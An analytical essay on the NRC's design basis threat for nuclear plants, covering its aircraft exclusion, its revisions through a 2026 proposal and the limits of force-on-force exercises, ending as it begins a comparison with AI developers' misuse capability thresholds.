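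GAO recommended that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for which factors to consider and how to weigh them. The NRC answered that its reasoned judgment did not require detailed criteria and "could be unduly restricted" by them, and that the voting record explained its decisions well enough. GAO replied that it was asking for general criteria, not a formula, and that the voting record showed the commissioners using different criteria.

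GAO had the stronger argument. The NRC could say publicly whether it considers cost, or how it treats a weapon that terrorists have used only abroad, without revealing any numbers, though it is right that a rigid list could work poorly for a new kind of weapon. Nine months after GAO's report, Jaczko wrote in his vote that the NRC still had no public criteria for choosing the attacker's characteristics and that both the commissioners and the public would benefit from a policy on this. The NRC repeated in its 2007 notice that detailed criteria would be too restrictive.

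### The case of aircraft

The exclusion of aircraft drew more public comment than anything else in the rule. In 2004 an advocacy group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, had petitioned the NRC to make plants build shields of steel beams, cables and netting at some distance from their important buildings, so that an airliner would hit the shield first. Supporters called the design "beamhenge". About 820 of the 919 comments on the proposed rule asked the NRC to consider this or a similar barrier. The comments are evidence that people were worried, but not that the shield would work. Organised campaigns can also generate many comments, and 528 of the 845 earlier comments on the petition were form letters.

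The NRC responded on what it called two tracks. It left prevention to other parts of the government, such as military air defence commands and the agencies that handle airport and airline security. Shooting down an airliner requires military weapons, and a private company would have very little time to identify a hostile aircraft and get permission to fire, possibly over a populated area.

On the other track, the NRC ordered licensees to plan how to keep the reactor core and the spent fuel cool after a large fire or explosion. It also commissioned engineering studies of a limited number of plants, which found that a crash was unlikely to both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health. The NRC concluded that these measures were sufficient and rejected the shield.

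The decision to leave prevention to the government follows from the "reasonably expected" test, since guards cannot fight an airliner. But the petitioners had asked for a structure, which a licensee can build without having missiles. In 1994 the NRC had required plants to install vehicle barriers, which are also structures. Its test excludes aircraft only if "defend" means that guards must be able to fight the attacker themselves.

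McGaffigan defended the decision partly on procedural grounds, arguing that this rule described attackers and that barriers belonged in a different rule. He also argued that the shield would add "almost no additional protection at exorbitant cost".

An air attack fits the test much better if the attackers arrive by air and then fight on the ground, where guards could engage them as they would people who came by road. Jaczko wanted the DBT to allow for this tactic in case intelligence pointed to it. In 2003, the staff had recommended against including it because they had found little use of it against fixed sites. Unlike the exclusion of airliners, which depended on what guards could do, this exclusion depended on how often terrorists had used the tactic.

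The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, the State of New York and a Californian group called San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace challenged the rule in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Public Citizen called the rule inadequate, in part because it did not require plants to defend against attacks like those of 11 September. The court ruled for the NRC in July 2009.

Hall accepted that "defend" meant active defence. She wrote that guards can fight attackers who come by truck, and the NRC may then supplement the guards with barriers, but that an aircraft is more like a missile because it leaves no surviving crew to fight. She added that aircraft are far fewer than trucks or boats and that the government regulates them much more closely. She rejected the claim that the NRC had invented a new test. In her view, the NRC's earlier decisions had long reflected two considerations: whether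 a threat was credible and whether private guards could reasonably engage it. She noted that the NRC had deliberately left the standard imprecise to preserve its own flexibility.

Hall found no evidence in the record that the NRC had used cost improperly. The petitioners had argued that only cost could explain a limit on the size of a guard force, since a company can always hire more guards. Hall answered that a plant might have trouble maintaining facilities for a private "standing army". A large enough force would presumably cause that trouble at any site, but she offered no evidence that plants were near that size.

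She also explained that the legal ban on considering cost is narrower than it sounds. Once the NRC had found that existing measures adequately protected against aircraft, it could lawfully have considered cost in deciding whether to add aircraft to the DBT. How far the ban reaches therefore depends heavily on what protection the NRC judges adequate.

The ruling established that the NRC may draw the line where it did, but did not decide whether it should. The court could overturn the rule only if the decision was arbitrary, capricious or contrary to law, and it could not substitute its own judgment for the agency's. Hall quoted an earlier decision that the NRC had not abandoned its duty by taking the considered view, "right or wrong", that other agencies were dealing with the air threat.

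Judge Sidney Thomas agreed that the test was a lawful way to divide the work between public and private forces. But he dissented on aircraft because he thought the NRC's reassuring conclusion contradicted every study in the record, including some the NRC had commissioned. Those studies found that some plants might not withstand the impact of a commercial jet. The majority thought it plausible that the measures already in place would prevent serious harm. This was a factual disagreement about the strength of the buildings. If Thomas was right, the NRC had taken aircraft out of the DBT while relying on a second track that might fail at some plants.

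Jaczko accepted the exclusion of aircraft attacks for existing reactors because licensees had prepared to limit the damage, but he wanted designers to build new ones to withstand a crash. In February 2009 the NRC announced a rule requiring applicants for new reactors to assess how well their designs could avoid or mitigate the effects of a large commercial aircraft crash. It still treated such a crash as beyond the design basis, so designers had to analyse an attack that guards did not have to be able to stop.

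## How are these specifications revised?

The NRC first put its DBTs into regulation in 1979 and has made two major revisions to the text since, in 1994 and 2007. Each revision came after an attack, although the NRC had regular opportunities to change the public description. In its 2007 notice, the NRC explains that it has reviewed the threat periodically since 1979 with law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

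### The vehicle bomb and the orders of 2003

In February 1993 a man drove a car through a gate at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and into its turbine building. Later that month, terrorists detonated a van bomb under the World Trade Center in New York. The NRC added a vehicle bomb to the sabotage DBT about a year and a half later.

The new text described a "four-wheel drive land vehicle bomb", which, read literally, left out a bomb in an ordinary van. The rule also exempted Category I facilities, which hold weapon-usable material, from the vehicle-bomb provision. The NRC did not correct either point in the regulation until 2007, when it extended the text to land vehicles in general, added a vehicle bomb to the theft DBT and ended the exemption for Category I fuel cycle facilities.

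In February 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered licensees to take interim measures, which included planning for an aircraft strike and looking for weaknesses in their computer systems. It supplemented the DBTs themselves on 29 April 2003, more than nineteen months after the attacks. It used an order, which binds particular licensees and which the NRC can issue without first asking for public comment.

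Under the April orders, power reactors and Category I facilities had to revise their plans for security, guard training and responding to an attack. They had to strengthen their guard forces, add patrols and barriers, check vehicles farther from the plant and screen employees more thoroughly.

The orders applied only to existing licensees. A company that built a new reactor would have been subject to the old text unless the NRC issued another order, and the public could still read only a description the NRC considered out of date. A new rule would fix both problems.

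### The 2005 Act and its 12 factors

Outsiders also asked for a new rule. The Committee to Bridge the Gap, whose 2004 petition proposed the aircraft shields, wanted the DBTs to cover the numbers, planning and commitment of the September 11 attackers, with a margin of safety. The Energy Policy Act, which became law in August 2005, required the NRC to start revising the DBT rule and to consider 12 factors.

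The NRC published a proposal three months later and took comments for 105 days, including an extension that the nuclear industry had requested. The final rule took effect in April 2007, five years and seven months after the attacks. The NRC dealt with the factors as follows:

| Factor in the 2005 Act | What the NRC did |
|---|---|
| 1. The events of 11 September 2001 | Added willingness to "kill or be killed" and attacks by several groups; did not commit itself to 19 attackers |
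| 2. Physical, cyber, biochemical and other threats | Added a cyber attack; kept incapacitating agents from the old rule |
| 3. Several coordinated teams with many people | Listed the formations the attackers could use; kept their number secret |
| 4. Help from several employees | Removed wording that suggested a single inside helper |
| 5. Suicide attacks | Wrote the attackers' willingness to die into the text |
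| 6. Threats from water and air | Added boats and a waterborne bomb; left out aircraft |
| 7. Large explosives and modern weapons | Loosened the wording on weapons; kept bomb sizes secret |
| 8. Sophisticated knowledge of the facility | Gave the attackers enough knowledge to choose their targets |
| 9. Fires, especially long ones | Left them out of the DBTs; relied on separate orders to limit damage |
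| 10. Attacks on spent fuel shipments | Issued a separate order and planned a separate rule |
| 11. Emergency planning for the public | Made changes outside the DBT rule |
| 12. Theft or diversion of material | Kept a separate theft DBT |

Some commenters complained that the NRC had not properly considered every factor. The NRC replied that Congress had required it to consider the factors but had not required it to write them into the rule. Congress's list included attackers, the effects of attacks and the emergency response, but a DBT describes only the attackers. The NRC therefore had a good reason to leave out fires, which are an effect of an attack.

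The factors that describe attackers mostly concern scale. They refer to a "large number of individuals", "several persons" helping from inside, and explosives "of considerable size". The public rule does not give these quantities, so readers can confirm that the NRC addressed these subjects but cannot tell how far it raised the level.

Some of the new wording also changed less than it seems to. The NRC said it had assumed since the first DBTs that attackers were willing to die, so the 2007 text only made this explicit. The requirement to defend against several groups was new to the sabotage DBT, but the theft DBT had already described attackers who could operate as two or more teams.

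Public comment had little effect on the substance of the NRC's proposal. The NRC lists only one resulting change, making the cyber attack explicit. It also reworded the passage on attack formations, but said that this did not alter the scope. The cyber attack was already familiar to licensees, who had been working on computer security under the 2002 and 2003 orders.

The NRC concluded that the final rule imposed no additional burden on existing licensees, who might at most have to update some references in their security plans. Licensees had been under orders to prepare for the new attacker for two and a half years by the time the public could comment on it. The rulemaking put the general requirements on the public record and extended them to future licensees, but the NRC had already made the important decisions about existing plants.

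### A fast route and a slow one

The NRC now has two ordinary ways to revise a DBT. It can change the rule, which requires it to publish a proposal, invite comments and answer them. It can also change the restricted guidance, including the adversary characteristics documents, without that process as long as the new details fit within the rule's text.

If the NRC learned from intelligence that attackers had started using larger vehicle bombs, for example, it could increase the size in the restricted documents without amending the public rule, which includes a vehicle bomb but gives no size. The rule lists no attack from the air, so to add an airliner the NRC would have to amend the rule, or issue an order if it thought the danger was urgent.

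The 2007 revision made the fast route more useful by removing phrases such as "four-wheel drive" and "several persons", which reduced the number of future changes that would conflict with the text. This helps when a threat changes quickly, but it gives the public a say in fewer important decisions. The NRC could also use the fast route to weaken the specification. If it reduced the number of attackers in a restricted document, the public rule would stay the same, so outsiders would have trouble finding out.

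There is some check on such changes. Under its backfit rule, the NRC must normally show that a new requirement for an existing plant would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the cost. In 2007 it used an exception for changes that redefine what protection is adequate. A commenter argued that every later change to the restricted documents would need its own analysis, and the NRC agreed to prepare a documented evaluation whenever it revised them because the threat had changed. That should at least leave a record of its reasons, although the public presumably won't see the sensitive parts.

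Revision can be slow even without public comment. The 2003 orders took nineteen months, and much of that time was presumably spent deciding how to define the attacker.

### The Department of Energy's DBT

The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons sites, had a similar delay. It sets the DBT for its own sites as internal policy and can change it without a public rulemaking, but it didn't issue its first new DBT after the September 11 attacks until May 2003.

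GAO gave several reasons for the delay in an April 2004 report on the department's nuclear security. The intelligence agencies were late with their joint assessment of the threat to nuclear weapons sites, and the department's own review took a long time. Officials also disagreed sharply about how capable future attackers would be and whether there would be enough money to defend against them. GAO found that the attacker in the new DBT was stronger than in the old one but, in most cases, weaker than in the intelligence assessment.

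The department gave its sites until the end of fiscal year 2006 to meet the new DBT. GAO thought this was unrealistic for some sites because the department had been slow to issue guidance and to prepare plans and budgets. In October 2004, before the sites had met the earlier version, the department made the DBT more demanding and moved the deadline to 2008. It revised the DBT again in 2005 and replaced it in 2008 with a graded security protection policy.

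Frequent revision also causes problems. A site may need years to get the money for a stronger building, construct it and train the guards. If the description changes every year or two, the site may finish its defences against one attacker after the department has replaced that attacker with another. The NRC avoided some of this by leaving its public text unchanged for long periods, but the description then lagged well behind the threat.

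### The June 2026 proposal

A presidential order, rather than an attack, prompted the NRC's latest revision. In Executive Order 14300, of 23 May 2025, President Trump directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. Section 5(g) requires the agency to revise its reactor security rules "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The NRC released its proposed security rule thirteen months after the order (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026).

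Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) describes the proposal as a 253-page "omnibus" covering many loosely related areas, from employees' drug tests to spent fuel storage. The public had about 30 days to comment, less than a third of the time the NRC had allowed for the much shorter DBT rule.

The NRC's security rule was still a proposal in late October 2026. On 28 October, gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, described a different rule as the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations finalised under the executive order. If the NRC adopts the security rule as proposed, the rule will take effect 30 days after publication, and licensees will have 180 days from publication to comply.

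The proposal would not change the attacker described in the DBTs. Apart from spelling changes throughout the security regulations, its list of amendments starts at § 73.2, after the DBTs in § 73.1. Power reactors would generally still have to protect against the sabotage DBT "as stated in § 73.1".

This fits poorly with one of the NRC's reasons for the change. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in the agency's press release that the security regulations had reflected "the threats and technologies of the past rather than the realities of today". If the threats are out of date, the obvious remedy is to revise the description of the attacker. The NRC may have done that in the restricted documents, but the published changes mainly concern how much protection a plant needs against the same attacker.

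### The same attacker, different duties

The NRC proposes to change how reliably a licensee must defeat the attacker, what harm it must prevent and which sites the DBT applies to.

Licensees must currently provide "high assurance" of protection. The proposal would replace this with "reasonable assurance", the term the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses for safety. The NRC cites its commissioners' 2016 decision that the two terms are "functionally equivalent" and that nobody should apply the security rules with a "zero risk" mentality.

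If the terms are equivalent, replacing "high" with "reasonable" would not lower the requirements for licensees. But an ordinary reader would take "high" to be more demanding, and so might an inspector or a judge. The change would therefore remove an argument for a stricter interpretation, even if the NRC has not accepted that argument since 2016. Neither term gives a probability of success, so outsiders can't measure the difference.

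The change in the harm to be prevented is more concrete. A power reactor's security programme must now prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal, it would have to prevent a release of radiation above a dose limit. For most reactors the limit comes from the rules on choosing a site, and is 25 rem for a person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area over any two-hour period. (A nuclear worker's normal limit is 5 rem a year.)

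The NRC's main reason for the change is that "core damage" means little for some new designs, which may not have a conventional core. A dose limit applies to any reactor and is closer to what the public cares about. But it permits some outcomes that the present rule is meant to prevent. If saboteurs melted part of a core but the containment building held, the security programme would fail under the present objective but could succeed under the new one.

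UCS objects that the proposal would allow radiation releases larger than the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the numbers support this. About half the core melted in that accident, but the NRC estimated that the highest dose at the site boundary was below 0.1 rem. The proposed limit is at least 250 times as high.

The NRC answers that existing reactors would meet the new objective by continuing to prevent core damage. They could, and owners have strong financial reasons to protect their reactors, but those reasons are weaker than a legal duty, and existing licensees could choose to adopt the new approach. The NRC seems unsure how useful the change is. It asked commenters how the new objective would affect current licensees and whether it would benefit future ones, since another section, § 73.100, already gives advanced reactors a flexible objective.

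The dose limit also helps determine which security duties apply. A target set is a minimum combination of equipment, structures and operator actions whose loss would probably cause a release above the limit. The proposal introduces "achievable" target sets, which must meet three further conditions: the DBT attacker can disable the set, staff cannot repair or contain the damage in time once the attackers can no longer interfere, and the result is an irreversible release above the limit.

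Suppose a small reactor can cool itself without pumps or operators, and an analysis shows that the DBT attacker could not cause a release above the limit no matter what it disabled. The plant would then have no achievable target set, and its owner would be exempt from the rest of § 73.55, the main section on reactor security, including the requirement for armed responders. Some other duties, such as cybersecurity and protecting sensitive information, would remain where they apply.

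If the reactor stays below the limit only when an operator takes a particular action in time, the owner would have to follow § 73.55 but could limit its security programme to making sure the operator can do so. If the attacker could still cause an irreversible release, the section would apply in full.

This is a sensible way to reward designs that are hard to sabotage. Under the present rules, a company that makes its reactor much safer may still have to maintain a guard force intended for a more dangerous one. But the approach relies heavily on the owner's analysis, which depends on the restricted description of the attacker. If the NRC later revised that description to include more people or better equipment, a plant that had no achievable target set might acquire one. The proposed paragraph on target sets requires licensees to watch for changes in their own equipment, but not for changes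 in the assumed attacker.

The proposal would let spent fuel storage sites with a general licence switch to a section of the rules that does not require protection against the DBT, if they are outside an operating reactor's protected area. The NRC argues that the fuel is in robust casks, that there is no operating reactor to sabotage, and that sites with the other type of licence already follow that section. Extending the less demanding treatment to more sites would remove much of the inconsistency that a commenter pointed out during the previous revision.

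The NRC also seems to have changed how it reads the DBT. The proposal would let licensees view Safeguards Information, the legal category that covers the restricted guide to the sabotage DBT, on networked computers if they use specified controls. One reason the NRC gives is "the design basis threat's focus on threats posed by non-state actors". In 2007 it said the rule did not focus on the attackers' identity or sponsorship. The wording of § 73.1 does not focus on non-state actors, and the NRC is not proposing to add that focus.

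### Savings and objections

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates that the whole package would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the rate used to discount future savings. The NRC would save $3.4 million to $6.7 million of this, and the industry would save the rest. The NRC also expects the changes to make new kinds of reactor easier to license and to let plants use better technology, such as cameras that work in the dark instead of a fixed level of lighting.

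Edwin Lyman of UCS says the "clear objective" is simply to save reactor owners money by letting them cut security staff and programmes. Reducing costs is a stated objective of both the executive order and the NRC. But the NRC's estimate of the savings, about $45 million to $52 million a year, does not suggest very deep cuts at most plants. That is roughly $1 million for each of the country's fifty-odd nuclear plant sites, and it includes savings unrelated to guards, such as fewer drug tests. Either the NRC expects most plants to change little, or its estimate leaves out much of what owners could save by using the new options.

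The proposal also contains stricter security requirements for Category II material, which is less sensitive than Category I but can include fuel for some advanced reactors. The NRC set the existing requirements in 1979. Studies after the 2001 attacks identified new weaknesses, and the NRC ordered extra measures at fuel facilities with Category I and Category III material. It developed none specifically for Category II, because only research and test reactors held such quantities and it had dealt with those separately. Now that companies want to use more of this material, the NRC proposes to fill the gap. UCS welcomes this part of the proposal, which is hard to explain as an attempt to save owners money.

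UCS's other main objection is to the proposed change in guard requirements. A power plant must currently have at least ten armed responders. The proposal would let each licensee determine its own minimum and, as UCS points out, even rely entirely on local police or other outside forces. Lyman argues that police have competing priorities, may arrive late, and lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists.

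The NRC would have to approve such an arrangement in advance, a requirement UCS does not mention in its statement. The licensee would also need barriers that delay the attackers until help arrives, and a plan for times when the police are unavailable. These conditions address the concern about late arrival better than the one about training, because police officers would not have to meet the training and qualification requirements that apply to a plant's own armed responders. The licensee would only have to offer them training and include them in its performance evaluations.

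Much would depend on how well the NRC checks the licensees' work. It would review a new applicant's security plan before approving it, but would use inspections to verify an existing licensee's changes under the new criteria. Judging whether a site's own analysis is sound takes more expertise than checking whether it has ten responders. UCS notes that the NRC recently eliminated its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, formed after the 2001 attacks, although the office's specialists may still work elsewhere in the agency. The NRC will also stop leading mock attacks by 2028 and instead observe exercises led by licensees, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

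## Does passing a test against the specified attacker show that a site is secure?

A security plan can look sound on paper even if the guards would run to the wrong door in an attack. To find such problems, the NRC tests sites against the DBT in mock attacks called force-on-force exercises. The agency's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 calls these exercises the most realistic evaluation of a site's defences "short of an actual attack". A 2005 law requires the NRC to hold them at least once every three years and to simulate the DBT as fully as practicable.

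### Turning the DBT into a mock attack

The DBT does not include a plan of attack, so someone has to write one before each exercise. For exercises that the NRC runs itself, its inspectors spend a week at the site studying the guards' positions and playing out possible attacks on a mock-up of the plant. They then write scenarios aimed at the site's likely weaknesses, with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. The mock attackers work out the details and rehearse, and the exercise takes place about two weeks later.

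The nuclear industry, rather than the NRC, manages the mock attackers as well as the defenders. According to a 2026 background paper by NRC staff, power reactors face one of two teams. NEI, the industry's trade association, manages one, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage the other. However, NRC inspectors and military advisers supervise the attackers and watch for conflicts of interest.

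During the exercise, the licensee's normal guards keep protecting the plant while a second group fights the mock attackers, using laser equipment that registers hits. At a reactor, the attackers try to reach and "destroy" a complete target set, whose loss would probably damage the core or expose the spent fuel.

The NRC calls an exercise effective if the guards protect the target set and ineffective if the attackers succeed. In its report for 2025 it also used "marginal", when the attackers destroyed only part of the set, and "indeterminate", when a problem such as a refereeing failure made the outcome unclear. Casualties are not part of these definitions, so a guard force could in principle lose most of its members and still pass. Leaving casualties out is reasonable for a test of whether the site can prevent a release of radiation.

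### Advance notice and the early results

The NRC's first programme of mock attacks began in 1991. By 1998 it had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and 27 of those 57 (47 per cent) had failed to stop the attackers, according to Lyman (2026) in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*.

GAO's *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003) covers all 80 evaluations that the NRC carried out up to September 2001, each of which could include several mock attacks. The NRC gave plants up to 12 months' notice so that they could assemble a second team of guards. Many also used the time to train their guards, add barriers or build new defensive positions.

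GAO found that the reports recorded such improvements at 45 of the 80 evaluations. Ten of those 45 plants (22 per cent) lost at least one mock attack, compared with 19 of the 35 plants with no recorded improvements (54 per cent).

This was not a controlled comparison, and plants that prepared harder may have been better run anyway. The records were also incomplete. Extra guards appear in the records for only 11 cases, but an NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 evaluations had used more guards than the security plan required, by an average of 80 per cent. Some of the 35 apparently unimproved plants therefore probably had extra guards too, and might have done worse without them.

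The licensees had a partial defence. At the NRC's *Briefing on Safeguards Performance Assessment* (1999), Richard Rosano, who led the agency's reactor safeguards section, said that licensees often kept more guards on duty than their plans required, for instance to cover sick leave. At those plants, real attackers might have faced the larger force too. But the NRC could enforce only the plan, so a licensee could pass with the larger force and reduce it the next day. The Department of Energy dealt with this by requiring its sites to write any improvements made for an exercise into their security plans.

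Rosano said that in the remaining evaluations licensees could use only the guards in their plans, and that backup guards would have to start from wherever they happened to be, such as the cafeteria. GAO dates the ban on extra guards to November 2000. The NRC completed only eight more evaluations before it suspended the programme in September 2001.

The mock attackers were also weaker than they should have been. GAO found that licensees had used off-duty guards, guards from other companies and even plant managers. None of them were trained in terrorist tactics, and some had an interest in losing. Most participants carried rubber guns, and referees had to guess who had hit whom.

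No evaluation included all the capabilities in the DBT. The official in charge told GAO that a full test would have been too rigorous and that too many attackers would have succeeded, so the programme might have been eliminated. The NRC complained that GAO's review was "of a historical nature" and ignored later improvements. GAO replied that the NRC had not yet set up a permanent replacement.

A plant that passed in those years had defeated an attacker weaker than the DBT, often with more guards than its plan required. A failure was much stronger evidence than a pass, because the plant had lost despite these advantages.

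GAO's figures add up to 29 failures in 80 evaluations, or 36 per cent. If 27 of those failures had occurred by 1998, as Lyman's count suggests, there were only two in the last 23 evaluations. The plants may have improved that quickly, or GAO and Lyman may have defined failure differently.

### What the recent results support

The NRC started a redesigned programme in November 2004. It reported to Congress that it completed 33 exercises in 18 inspections in 2025. Thirty were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. From 2018 to 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, with between zero and two each year.

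Lyman estimates that about five to ten per cent of plants have failed each year recently. The NRC counts exercises rather than plants, but its figures are roughly consistent with this. In 2025 there were two failures in 33 exercises, or 6 per cent. If they happened at different sites, 11 per cent of the sites inspected that year failed. Failures have averaged one a year since 2018, and perhaps 18 sites are inspected in a normal year, which suggests a rate near the bottom of Lyman's range.

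This is a large improvement on 47 per cent, particularly since the NRC has strengthened the DBT and made the exercises more realistic. But the licensee still knows when the exercise will happen, and the inspectors give it the approved attack plans beforehand so that it can prepare the simulations and the referees' instructions. The guards who will defend the site in the exercise presumably don't see the plans, but some of their colleagues do.

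A single site's pass is weaker evidence than the industry's record. Suppose a guard force would lose one in five attacks by the DBT attacker. If two exercises are independent, the force would pass both 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), staff preferred two exercises per inspection because a single one may end quickly, involve few of the guards or test only one narrow line of attack.

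A pass supports the claim that the guards who took part could stop the chosen attack when they knew an exercise was coming. This is useful evidence because a mock attack tests whether guards, barriers and alarms work together. NRC staff report that exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors could not have found in a security plan. For example, exercises have led to advice on how guards should move and identify targets to avoid shooting each other.

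But one pass is weak evidence of how the same site would perform against a different plan of attack or with a different shift on duty. It isn't direct evidence about a threat beyond the DBT. The test also leaves out most of the cyber attack in the DBT, which the NRC inspects separately. Cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025, compared with five from force-on-force inspections. Nearly all the findings were of very low significance, and the NRC expects the number to fall as licensees' programmes mature.

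The NRC gave every ineffective exercise since 2018 its lowest rating, "very low security significance". That is surprising for a mock attack in which the guards lost an entire target set. NRC staff argue that simulations and time-outs can distort the outcome, so a site that loses an exercise might not lose a real fight. They are probably right about some cases, but the same distortions can also help the guards, which is a reason to discount passes too.

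### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. It belongs to the Department of Energy, so the NRC's rules do not apply. In 2012 its security budget was about $150 million, and it had a reputation as one of the most secure facilities in the country.

Early on 28 July 2012, three peace protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at Y-12 and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. They defaced the building and hammered on its wall, and a guard took about 20 minutes to arrive, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

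The alarms had worked, and the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes what went wrong afterwards. A fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months, so an officer used a movable one. It showed the intruders, but the officer missed them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance workers, who they said often turned up at night without warning. The first guard to reach the protesters noticed them only when they walked up to his vehicle to surrender.

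None of these failures depended on the attackers' strength. The guards didn't realise that they were under attack, so the protesters didn't have to outfight anyone. POGO reports that false alarms were routine at Y-12, and a senior official told the Inspector General that they might have made the guards complacent. A scheduled mock attack is a poor way to find this problem, because guards who know an exercise is under way are much more likely to take an alarm seriously.

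Planning for a strong attacker is supposed to cover weaker ones too. That works for walls and firepower, but a site also needs people to notice an intrusion. The broken camera and ignored alarms at Y-12 would have helped a strong attacker too, so the site's failure against three protesters was also evidence of weakness in its defence against a large, armed team.

Federal officials had rated the site's security highly, but their ratings drew on quarterly reports based on the contractors' assessments of themselves. In May 2012, two months before the break-in, a Department of Energy office had concluded that the site's systems gave a high probability of detecting intruders. The Inspector General didn't dispute this but pointed out that the review had covered only the alarm system. The alarms did detect the protesters, so the review was right about detection.

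The break-in does not prove that a site can pass a force-on-force exercise, or mock attack, and then fail against protesters, because the Inspector General described ratings and assessments, not exercise results. The protesters also never got inside the building, which had further protection.

Y-12 did, however, provide direct evidence of a leak. After the break-in, the department sent inspectors to test the guards' knowledge and skills. The night before a written test, an inspector found a copy in a guard supervisor's patrol vehicle. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) confirmed that the questions and answers had reached many of the people due to take it. The guard contractor's staff said they had not intended to cheat. The Inspector General had no direct evidence to the contrary but found their account hard to believe.

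The inspectors had sent the test to the site's main contractor to check its accuracy, partly because federal officials there often lacked detailed knowledge of guard operations. The contractor passed it on to the guard company. In 2004 the Inspector General had already found that two guards at Y-12 had been able to see computer simulations of four test scenarios in advance.

### The April 2026 vote

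In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted to have licensees run the exercises. Under the memo recording the decision, *Staff Requirements* (2026), the NRC will keep running one exercise per inspection during the current three-year cycle, which ends in 2028. Licensees can take a larger part in writing the scenarios during that time. After that, the NRC will observe a single exercise that the licensee runs. The staff must submit a plan for the change by June 2028.

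NRC managers cancelled the original evaluation programme in 1998, after years of poor results. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the evaluations, and other staff formally objected, and the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, had it reinstated. According to Lyman, the industry then proposed to run its own exercises with the NRC as an observer, which Orrik called "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman says the NRC was about to adopt the proposal when the September 11 attacks made doing so politically difficult.

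The case for more exercises by licensees is weaker now that they hold annual exercises of their own in addition to the NRC's. It was reasonable when the NRC visited each plant only about once every eight years, because frequent practice can keep guards sharp in a way that a rare inspection cannot. At the time, an NRC task force had recommended small drills every quarter and a large exercise every two years.

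The NRC gives several reasons for the change. In a public fact sheet, *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), the agency says its revised security inspections will use about half the previous resources, in line with the presidential order that also prompted the June 2026 proposed rule. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that licensees "know their facilities better than we do" and would make the scenarios more realistic. He added that the NRC would still choose the target within the plant.

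Efficiency is a weak reason for handing over the exercises. NRC staff had estimated that their own proposals would cut security inspections at each plant from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, even with NRC-run exercises increased to two per inspection. Those exercises accounted for only 48 to 69 of the remaining hours, so handing them over can save little more inspection time, though the NRC will also save on equipment and travel.

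Groom's argument about knowledge is better, since a plant's staff may know of weaknesses that an inspector would miss in a week. Similarly, Y-12's contractor received the guards' test because it knew the site better than the federal officials did. But a plant's staff also have a reason not to choose those weaknesses for a test.

In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman objects to the conflict of interest, compares the future exercises to professional wrestling, and says they violate the NRC's mandate from Congress. The 2005 law requires the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results, but only as the commission finds "necessary and appropriate", which gives the commissioners considerable discretion. Whether watching a licensee's exercise satisfies their duty to "conduct" evaluations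 is a separate legal question.

The best support for the objection comes from NRC staff, who list three protections against conflicts of interest in NRC-run exercises: an independent team of attackers, standard laser equipment supplied by the NRC, and scenarios written by the NRC. They add that the licensee-run exercises the NRC observes have none of these. The commissioners told the staff to prepare to move away from the NRC's equipment and attackers, but did not mention conflicts of interest in their memo.

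The loss of the attacking team may matter less than it seems, because the industry already manages the teams. Lyman says that the NRC supplied the attackers under the old programme, but GAO found that licensees had used their own guards and managers. Control of the scenario is probably more important, since a licensee can give skilled, motivated attackers a plan that its guards are well placed to defeat. The NRC could prevent this by reviewing the scenarios, and according to the fact sheet it will keep the authority to approve them. It is not yet clear how closely the NRC will review them once it is only an observer.

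NRC staff also plan to adopt an industry-developed scoring system that limits how many DBT attributes a scenario can combine, and to stop staging some tactics that are difficult to simulate fairly. The limit could make the composite attacker more believable. But a site that passes will have faced only part of the DBT, and with fewer exercises it will take longer to test the rest.

The commissioners also approved dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective". NRC staff say these encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios, and Groom expects both sides to learn more without them. This could well be true, because a licensee that fears a bad result has a reason to argue for an easier test. But the NRC will also stop making the formal judgments it has reported to Congress each year. The commissioners told the staff to adjust their oversight promptly if performance declines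 significantly, but without a count of failures, outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether performance has declined.

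## Which attackers do AI misuse thresholds describe?

AI developers mostly write their own descriptions of the attacker, in the capability thresholds of their published safety frameworks. Twelve companies had published such a framework by December 2025, and nine of the frameworks contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

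Thresholds usually describe the attacker in only a phrase or two. The table below covers five developers' main thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, plus one OpenAI threshold for cyberattacks. The wording for the last three developers is as quoted by METR. Google DeepMind's entry is from version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added a new kind of capability level.

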